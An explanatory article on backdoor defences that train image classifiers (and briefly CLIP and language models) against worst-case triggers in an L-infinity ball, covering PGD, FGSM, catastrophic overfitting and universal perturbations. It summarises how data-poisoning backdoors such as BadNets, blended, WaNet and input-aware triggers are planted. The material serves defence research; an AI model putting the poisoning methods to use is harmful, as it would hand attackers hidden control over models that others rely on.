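# Training a backdoor defence against worst-case triggers inside an L-infinity bound

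## What is a worst-case trigger, and what does it mean to train against one?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a hidden pattern, called the *trigger*. A defender who suspects a backdoor usually does not know what the trigger looks like, so some defences assume only that it is small, by a definition the defender sets in advance. The defender searches all input changes that fit this definition for the one that does the most harm, called the worst-case trigger, and then trains the model until that change does little harm. The worst-case trigger may look nothing like the pattern the attacker planted.

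Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its *weights*, to lower a *loss*, which measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels in the training data.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American traffic signs that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they had a particular sticker on them. They pasted the sticker onto training photographs, changed the labels to "speed limit", and trained the network on the result. The altered photographs are *poisoned* examples, "speed limit" is the *target class*, and the trained network is a *poisoned model*.

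Gu and colleagues tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On signs without stickers, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. A customer who tests such a network only on signs without stickers therefore has little reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

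That attacker controlled the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a weaker attacker who doesn't know the model, can't see the other training data, and can only add a few pictures. About 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 were enough for the attack to work more than 90% of the time.

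### Adversarial examples

Models that nobody has tampered with also fail on small changes to their inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a network misclassify an image. They computed the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*.

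In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a pattern and the network learns to respond to it. To make an adversarial example, the attacker must instead calculate a pattern that already works on the network as it is. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas their own attack introduces the fault on purpose.

The line is less sharp from the defender's side. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier answer "tennis ball", though nobody poisoned its training data. They argue that a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every backdoor defence must make some. The defences here assume a limit on the trigger's size. A triggered image is then a slightly altered input that the model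 gets wrong, so the defender can use tools built for adversarial examples.

### The L-infinity ball

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, which on the scale used here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of amounts to add to them. Its *L-infinity norm*, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest single change in that list, ignoring sign. The *L-infinity ball* of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all perturbations with

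$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ is the *budget*.

An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. For example, with a budget of 0.03, an image of four grey pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 can become 0.23, 0.47, 0.73 and 0.87, because no pixel changes by more than 0.03. It can't become 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, because the last pixel changes by 0.10. Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels, so papers tend to write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, allows each value to move by up to eight levels.

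Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 raises the output by about $96m$, as much as changing 96 values of average weight from 0 to 1. The same method works on deep networks, although they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change an image classifier's answer with a budget of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

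### Four kinds of trigger

Four attacks recur throughout the research on these defences, and they sit very differently with respect to the ball.

The BadNets trigger is a **fixed patch**. If $x$ is the clean image, $t$ the pattern and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies value by value. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, use a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels. It covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, but a black square over a white pixel changes the value by 1, far more than any budget of a few 255ths permits.

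A **blended** trigger spreads over the whole picture. Chen and colleagues mixed a faint cartoon of Hello Kitty into photographs of faces:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha k,$$

where $k$ is the cartoon and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The change is $\alpha(k-x)$, so no value moves by more than $\alpha$, and the trigger is certain to fit in the ball if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. In practice attackers often blend more heavily than that. Chen and colleagues used $\alpha=0.2$ to hide a pair of sunglasses in their poisoned photographs, which can move a value by 51 brightness levels. They also note that the attacker can blend faintly in the training data, where somebody might look, and strongly at the time of the attack.

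*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, rather than an added pattern. The attackers draw random shifts at a coarse grid of points, smooth them into a gentle distortion, and apply that same distortion to every image they poison. Networks trained on these images alone tended to pick up pixel-level artefacts of the process, so the attackers also trained on images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, which taught the network to respond only to the chosen warp. In an inspection test, people took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, against at most 8.7% of the triggered images from each of four older attacks. An image that looks unchanged to a person can still lie outside a small L-infinity ball, because a shift of less than a pixel at a sharp edge can turn a dark value into a bright one.

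The **Input-Aware** attack gives every image its own trigger, so a defender has no single pattern to recover. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) train a second network, a generator, to produce a pattern for each image. A penalty keeps the patterns from looking alike, and the classifier also trains on correctly labelled images that carry another image's pattern. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class for 99.32% of images carrying their own pattern, and still gave the correct class for 88.16% of images carrying a pattern made for a different image.

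### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe how a poisoned model behaves, and how well a defence has worked. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Write $f$ for the model, $g(x)$ for the image with its trigger, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class:

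$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x : y\neq t,\ f(g(x)) = t\}}{\#\{x : y\neq t\}} .$$

The words "from other classes" affect the attack success rate. If the target class's own images counted, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set of ten equally common classes, because it would correctly assign those images to the target class. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) leave those images out. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't exclude them, so a gap of a few points between two papers may come from how they count.

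Neither number means much alone. A model that gives the same non-target answer to everything has an ASR of zero.

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the general form of training against a worst case. In words: choose the weights that make the largest loss any allowed perturbation can cause as small as possible. As a formula,

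$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$.

The *inner maximisation* fixes the weights and searches the ball for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The defender runs this attack on their own model, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps to increase the loss while keeping the perturbation inside the ball. The *outer minimisation* then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. This procedure, called *adversarial training*, alternates between the two because the worst perturbation for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

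The formula is appealing because if the largest loss in the ball is small, the loss is guaranteed to be small for every perturbation in the ball, no matter who devised it or how.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, applied the idea to backdoors. They search for one universal perturbation to add to every input, like a fixed trigger, while other defences compute a separate perturbation for each input. An attacker wants low loss on the target class, but the defender does not know which class that is. They therefore maximise the loss on the correct class, because a successful trigger must stop the model from predicting that class, whatever the target.

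The trigger can stay unknown for a similar reason, and Wei and colleagues turn it into a short proof. Suppose the trigger's change to each image lies in the ball. Take any image from outside the target class that the trigger sends to the target class. The triggered version is a misclassified point inside the ball, so an exact search for misclassified points would count this image as a failure too. Every success for the backdoor is therefore also a success for the worst-case search:

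$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \le R_{\text{adversarial}},$$

where the left side is the share of these images that the trigger sends to the target class, and the right side is the share that some perturbation in the ball can make the model misclassify. Push the right side down to zero and the left side has to follow.

The proof holds only if the trigger is in the ball and the search finds the true maximum. A black-and-white patch is outside the ball at the usual perturbation budgets, and PGD only approximates the maximum. The inequality also covers only the images the defender checks and does not apply directly to new ones. Even when all these conditions hold, the bound can be very loose, since most of the adversarial examples in the ball may be unrelated to the backdoor. Wei and colleagues found that training a poisoned model against all of them made the backdoor risk fluctuate and significantly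 reduced clean accuracy.

### The defence's own objective

The defender can replace classification error as the loss $L$ in the min-max problem with any loss $J$, provided the search raises $J$ and the training lowers it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses PGD in an L-infinity ball with different losses. In one of its defences, PGD raises the classification loss on the source data. In another, PGD raises the disagreement between the model's predictions on the clean and the perturbed input, a loss that needs no correct label.

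Backdoor defences use this freedom to direct the search. According to the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), they differ from ordinary adversarial training in using a search objective designed to produce stand-ins for backdoored images. Wei and colleagues, for instance, look for perturbations that make the poisoned model and the model under repair give the same wrong answer, as a surviving trigger would.

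Other defence objectives don't use classes at all. Wang and colleagues defend CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and matches them up. Their perturbation moves an image's vector as far as possible from its original position, and training pulls it back. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, defend language models. Words can't be adjusted slightly, as pixels can, so they perturb the vectors that represent the words, moving each coordinate by a fixed amount to make the model's internal activations change as much as possible from one layer to the next. Training then reduces these changes. Both defences also need a term for ordinary performance in the training loss, because a network that gave every image the same vector would be perfectly stable but useless.

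Wang and colleagues tested whether a search that knows neither the trigger nor the target can find a backdoor this way, using 256 images and two poisoned CLIP models. In one model, the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image. The perturbation that moved the vectors most also raised the probability of the attacker's target class by 30.61 percentage points over a random starting perturbation, the largest rise among 1,000 classes. In the other model, the trigger was a small patch, and the same kind of search raised the target's probability by only 0.11 points. Leaving out the target did no harm in the first model, but the L-infinity ball was the wrong shape for the patch in the second, because it limits how much each pixel can change rather than how many pixels can change.

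### Repairing a model, or training one on suspect data

A defender may face either of two situations. In the first, the defender receives a finished model that may be poisoned, for example by downloading it from a public repository, and has a small set of clean, correctly labelled data, far too little to train a good model from scratch. The defender must repair the model without damaging it. Zeng, Wei, Wang, Min and their colleagues all work in this setting.

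In the second, the defender controls the training but not the data. Gao and colleagues study the case where a developer collects images and labels from the internet, cannot check them all, and still wants to train a sound model on them. They assume the developer has no clean dataset.

The formula is the same for repairing a model and for training on suspect data, but the labels differ. During repair, every image the defender perturbs has its correct label, so lowering the worst-case loss trains the model to keep predicting the correct label. In suspect data, some images already carry the trigger and the attacker's label. For those images, the inner search looks for perturbations that would make the model stop predicting the attacker's label, and the outer step trains the model to keep predicting it.

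## How is the worst perturbation inside the ball found?

Defenders approximate the worst perturbation because they cannot try every one in the ball. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image could only go up, go down or stay the same, the number of combinations would have 1,466 digits. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that finding the optimal adversarial example for a neural network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

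Random guessing is a poor way to approximate the worst perturbation, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on handwritten digits with random noise added still misclassified 86.2% to 90.4% of adversarial examples, about the same as a network with no defence (89.4%). Training on perturbations calculated to cause errors cut the error rate to 17.9%.

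The calculation uses the *gradient* of the loss with respect to the image, a list with one number per input value for how fast the loss rises as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, the same operation that ordinary training uses to adjust the weights.

### The sign step

Suppose the loss is linear close to the image $x$. If $g$ is the gradient at $x$, then

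$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each term in the sum involves only one input value, and the L-infinity ball limits each value separately, so the defender can solve the problem one value at a time. As in the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, the best move is the full budget in the direction of the sign, with the gradient in place of the weights:

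$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{rise in loss} = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| .$$

A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as a pixel with a huge one. It only contributes less to the rise.

The new image must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Take four pixels with a budget of 0.03:

| Pixel | Gradient | Sign step | New value | Predicted rise in loss |
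|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | +0.03 | 0.23 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | −2.0 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.060 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| 0.98 | 1.0 | +0.03, cut to +0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

Without the limit on pixel values, the predicted rise would be 0.03 × 3.6 = 0.108. The last pixel can increase by only 0.02, so the predicted rise is only 0.098.

Cutting a value back to its permitted range is a simple case of *projection*, which replaces a point outside a set with the nearest point inside it. An L-infinity ball is a box, so the nearest point comes from clipping each coordinate of $\delta$ to the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The defender then clips each pixel of $x+\delta$ to the interval from 0 to 1. This second clip can't push the image back out of the ball, because the original pixel was already valid and clipping only moves the new value towards it. The survey *Adversarial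 Examples* (2017) combines both clips in one formula, which for pixels between 0 and 1 reads

$$\mathrm{clip}(x'_i) = \min\{1,\ x_i+\varepsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x_i-\varepsilon,\ x'_i\}\}.$$

### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the sign step into an attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the clean image.
2. Add $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ to the image.
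3. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

FGSM finds the true maximum, apart from rounding, if the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the ball. This is true of logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

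The worst perturbation is harder to find for deep networks. Many consist of linear pieces joined together, and the gradient changes at each join. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and finds that it crosses many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The gradient at the clean image can therefore be a poor guide to how the loss changes near the end of the step.

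### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) With a step size $\alpha$ and $K$ steps, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation, drawing each $\delta_i$ uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
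2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$.
3. Add $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient to $\delta$.
4. Clip $\delta$ to the ball and $x+\delta$ to valid pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ steps are complete.

The step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $K$ have to fit the budget $\varepsilon$. If $K\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, a search that starts near the centre never reaches the edge of the ball, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the search jumps between corners. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, so a pixel could move up to 14/255 in total. For MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3.

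More steps find more failures. The CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the seven-step search and 45.8% under a 20-step one. The defender can also find more failures by restarting the search from other random points and keeping the most harmful result. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with one 40-step run to 90.4% with 20 runs. Mądry and colleagues didn't use restarts in training, because each image gets a new random start in every *epoch* (one pass through the training data).

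Nobody can check directly how close PGD comes to the real maximum, but Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do significantly better. They acknowledge that there could still be an isolated peak that gradients don't lead to. This matters for backdoors because the networks they tested had no planted triggers, and a network trained to react to one particular pattern might have such a peak.

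### Untargeted and targeted search

The searches above are *untargeted*. They raise the loss on the correct label and accept any wrong answer. A *targeted* search instead looks for a perturbation that produces one chosen class $t$, by lowering the loss on that class. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, note that this takes two changes to PGD: replace the correct label with $t$ and reverse the sign of the step,

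$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big[\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, t)\big)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection.

When a dataset has many similar classes, an untargeted search may only change the network's prediction from one breed of dog to another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for each image, which can change the prediction from a dog to an aeroplane.

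A backdoor defender doesn't know the attacker's target class, so a targeted search has to try every class. That takes ten searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Untargeted search needs only one per image, but it tends to end at whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which may not be the attacker's.

### Updating the weights: Danskin's theorem

Once the search has produced a perturbation, the defender treats it as fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. This step ignores the fact that the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem (1967) gives the conditions under which ignoring that shift is safe.

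Write the worst-case loss on one image as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The theorem requires that

- the set $S$ of allowed perturbations is non-empty and compact (here, closed and bounded), as the L-infinity ball is;
- for every $\delta$ in $S$, the loss is differentiable in the weights;
- the gradient with respect to the weights is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

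If all of this holds, the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*\in S^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is simply

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

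For a very small change in the weights, the movement of the worst perturbation then has no first-order effect on the loss. A small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss, unless the gradient is zero. (Zeng and colleagues, in their repair method, do track how the perturbation responds to the weights, through a quantity called the implicit hypergradient.)

This argument fails when perturbations tie for the largest loss. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie, with loss gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ with respect to those weights. If the search returns only the first perturbation, training moves the weights by $-t(2, 1)$ for some small $t$. The loss on the first perturbation falls by $5t$, but the loss on the second rises by $t$. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises however small the step is. Moving against the average of the two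 gradients would have lowered both losses.

Mądry and colleagues overlooked this case when they stated, as a corollary, that a non-zero gradient at *any* maximiser gives a direction of descent. Their proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but with ties, moving the opposite way doesn't necessarily lower it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample and a remedy in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The remedy, also described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), is to collect several adversarial examples for each image and find the combination of their gradients that lowers the worst-case loss fastest. On CIFAR-10 it improved robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. Plain PGD training still performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation,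 both very common components, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

Real networks also violate the theorem's conditions. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it isn't differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still needs a true maximiser. If the direction is calculated at a point that isn't a maximiser, it can be zero and training can stall.

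The more serious gap is that PGD usually finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues respond by considering a smaller set of perturbations in which that local maximum is the highest point. The theorem applies to that set, so the training step makes progress against a weaker adversary. This is a fair defence of the step, but it doesn't guarantee progress against the full ball. The better reason to trust the procedure is that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training in their experiments.

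### A weak search measures too little

Whatever perturbation $\hat\delta$ the search returns, it lies in the ball, so

$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) \le \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The search gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Mummadi and colleagues observe, and the defender trains the network to reduce this bound. The bound can fall because the network has become more robust, or because the network has changed in a way that makes the search fail while the true maximum stays high.

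When the search is imperfect, the inequality $R_{\text{backdoor}} \le R_{\text{adversarial}}$ does not guarantee protection. The share of images on which the search succeeds is also at most $R_{\text{adversarial}}$, so reducing that share to zero does not limit $R_{\text{backdoor}}$. The attacker's trigger may be among the perturbations that the search missed.

Strong searches need much more computation, however. PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ backward passes to perturb the images and one more to update the weights, where ordinary training needs one in total. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared training times on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using the same techniques to speed up each method. Seven-step PGD training took 68.8 minutes and reached 50.69% accuracy against a strong PGD attack, while the paper's best FGSM training took 12.17 minutes and reached 46.06%.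 Defenders can also save time by sharing one perturbation among all the images and refining it as training goes on. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) did this with about twice the computation of ordinary training. Many steps are practical for repairing a model with a few hundred clean images, but someone training from scratch on a large dataset will be tempted to use one.

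### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks can leave a network with no robustness to multi-step ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and got 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% on FGSM images and 0.0% on PGD images. Accuracy can be higher on FGSM images than on clean ones because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation can therefore carry information about the label, which a network can learn to use.

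Wong and colleagues named the sudden version of this failure *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network that had been gaining robustness loses all of it against PGD within about one epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse around epoch 23 of FGSM training. Accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a defender who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have thought the training was succeeding. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a different one-step attack.

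Wong and colleagues addressed this by starting FGSM from a random point in the ball. When FGSM started at zero, their network finished with 0.00% accuracy against PGD. A random start raised accuracy to 44.01%, and also lengthening the step slightly, to 10/255, raised it to the 46.06% above. With a step of 16/255, accuracy collapsed again.

One proposed explanation is that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed to a corner of the ball, where each value changes by exactly $\varepsilon$ up or down. This removed the variety that a random start provides, but the network was as robust as with ordinary PGD training (50.64% against 50.48%). They found that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more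 accurate over short distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with no random start and its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%).

Random starts do not solve the problem permanently either. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy against PGD was zero again at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

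During a collapse, the gradient at an image no longer points the same way as the gradients at nearby points in the ball, so the assumption behind the sign step fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their method, *GradAlign*, adds a penalty to the training loss when the cosine is low. It prevented the collapse in their experiments, even at larger budgets. This explanation describes the loss surface but doesn't identify what the network has learned instead of robustness.

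### A backdoor that nobody planted

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added features to ordinary photographs to make the classes easy to tell apart. They found that these features could cause the collapse by giving the network a shortcut to learn.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the shortcut is a kind of backdoor. In this account, the FGSM perturbations for each class come to share a pattern, and the network learns to recognise the class from that pattern, as a poisoned model recognises a trigger. Unlike in a poisoned model, there is no attacker and the pattern leads to the correct label. PGD perturbations lack the pattern, so the network fails on them.

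If the network depends on class patterns, suppressing them should prevent the collapse. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using a large budget of 16/255. They kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a training term that pushed each image's perturbation away from its class average. The collapse didn't happen on either dataset or with either of the two network designs.

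They also borrowed two ideas from research on backdoors. One was to take a collapsed network and fine-tune it on clean images for an epoch, a standard way to weaken a backdoor, before going back to FGSM training. The other started from the observation that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average for their layer. A penalty on such outlying weights during training prevented the collapse too. The final CIFAR-10 networks scored as follows:

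| Training method | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| With class patterns suppressed | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% |
| With clean fine-tuning after the collapse | 73.79% | 44.48% | 34.35% |
| With a penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% |

These methods raise accuracy from zero, but they are not strong defences. Under AutoAttack, a tougher set of attacks, the network with the weight penalty kept only 15.70% accuracy. Fine-tuning is also less dependable than it looks in the table. Training was stable in all three runs that updated all the weights, but it failed in all three that updated only the first layers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return after fine-tuning. GradAlign, which had worked at large budgets for Andriushchenko and Flammarion, ended at 0.00% against PGD in Zhao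 and colleagues' comparison.

The experiments make the backdoor account plausible but don't settle it. Suppressing the class patterns gives the most direct evidence, since it acts on the proposed cause. The weight penalty gives weaker evidence, because outlying weights could accompany many kinds of shortcut. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the perturbation directions for different classes were clearly distinct early in training but overlapped completely after the collapse. If the directions had come to carry class labels, one would expect them to differ. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway in the network has taken over the gradient. For one of their two training methods, they suggest that the class patterns make up only a small part of each perturbation.

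The comparison with deliberately planted patterns holds only for weaker patterns. Zhao and colleagues applied the weight penalty to "unlearnable" data, in which somebody has added a faint pattern to every training image, one pattern per class, so that networks learn the patterns instead of the pictures. With patterns of up to 4/255, ordinary training gave 17.50% accuracy on clean images. The penalty raised this to 86.71%, close to the 86.95% from adversarial training, in less than half the time. With patterns of up to 8/255, the penalty gave only 46.57%, while adversarial training still gave 86.32%. Zhao and colleagues think that a network can link a stronger pattern to its label without any unusual weights, which leaves the penalty nothing to act on. They have not yet extracted the class patterns from a collapsed network and used them to cause a collapse on purpose, which would test their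 theory more directly.

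## Should one perturbation serve every input, or should each input have its own?

The searches in the previous section mostly compute a new perturbation for each image. An attacker with a fixed trigger has less freedom, because the same pattern must work on every image. A defender who expects such a trigger can search for the universal perturbation that does the most damage across the dataset. Training against one pattern reduces clean accuracy less than training against a separate one for each image, but it can leave the model vulnerable to triggers that vary from image to image.

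Universal perturbations also work on unpoisoned networks. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attribute this to class boundaries that run in related directions around different images, so a perturbation that pushes one image across a boundary tends to push others across too. Mummadi and colleagues found that such a perturbation made an undefended ImageNet network give nearly every image the same wrong class, much as a trigger would, although their search had not targeted any class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call backdoors a weaker version of universal perturbations, because a backdoor attacker has to change the model as well as the input.

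### Three risks and their order

A *risk* is an average loss over the data. Mummadi and colleagues compare three of them:

$$\rho_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The *expected risk* is the average loss on unaltered images. The *universal risk* is the largest average loss that one shared perturbation can cause. The *adversarial risk* is the average loss when every image gets its own worst perturbation. The last two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average.

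For every model,

$$\rho_{\text{exp}} \le \rho_{\text{uni}} \le \rho_{\text{adv}} .$$

The left inequality holds because the ball contains the zero perturbation, which gives the expected risk, so the maximum over the ball is at least that large. For the right inequality, let $\delta^*$ be the worst universal perturbation. On each image, the loss under $\delta^*$ is at most the largest loss any perturbation in the ball can cause. Averaging both sides over all images gives $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ on the left and $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ on the right.

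The two choices can give very different error rates. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and for each image there is one perturbation that fools the model on that image and no other. The error rate is then 0% with no perturbation (the expected risk), 1% with the worst single perturbation for all images (the universal risk) and 100% when each image has its own (the adversarial risk).

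### What the order means for triggers

If an attacker adds the same pattern to every image and the pattern fits in the ball, it is one of the perturbations in the universal maximum. The universal risk therefore limits the attack success rate (ASR). Let $\pi$ be the share of images that belong to the target class. A trigger that succeeds on a share $A$ of the other images causes errors on at least $A(1-\pi)$ of all images, so

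$$A \le \frac{\rho_{\text{uni}}}{1-\pi},$$

where $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ counts errors. With ten equally common classes and a universal risk of 9%, no such trigger can have an ASR above 10%.

Per-input training also covers this trigger, since $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ is larger still, but it trains the model against many perturbations that no fixed trigger could produce. Mummadi and colleagues compared per-input and universal perturbations on street scenes and found that a perturbation made for one image can erase existing details, such as the edge of a windowsill. An attacker making a universal perturbation doesn't know where the edges will be, so they can't erase them and have to add a pattern strong enough to dominate any image.

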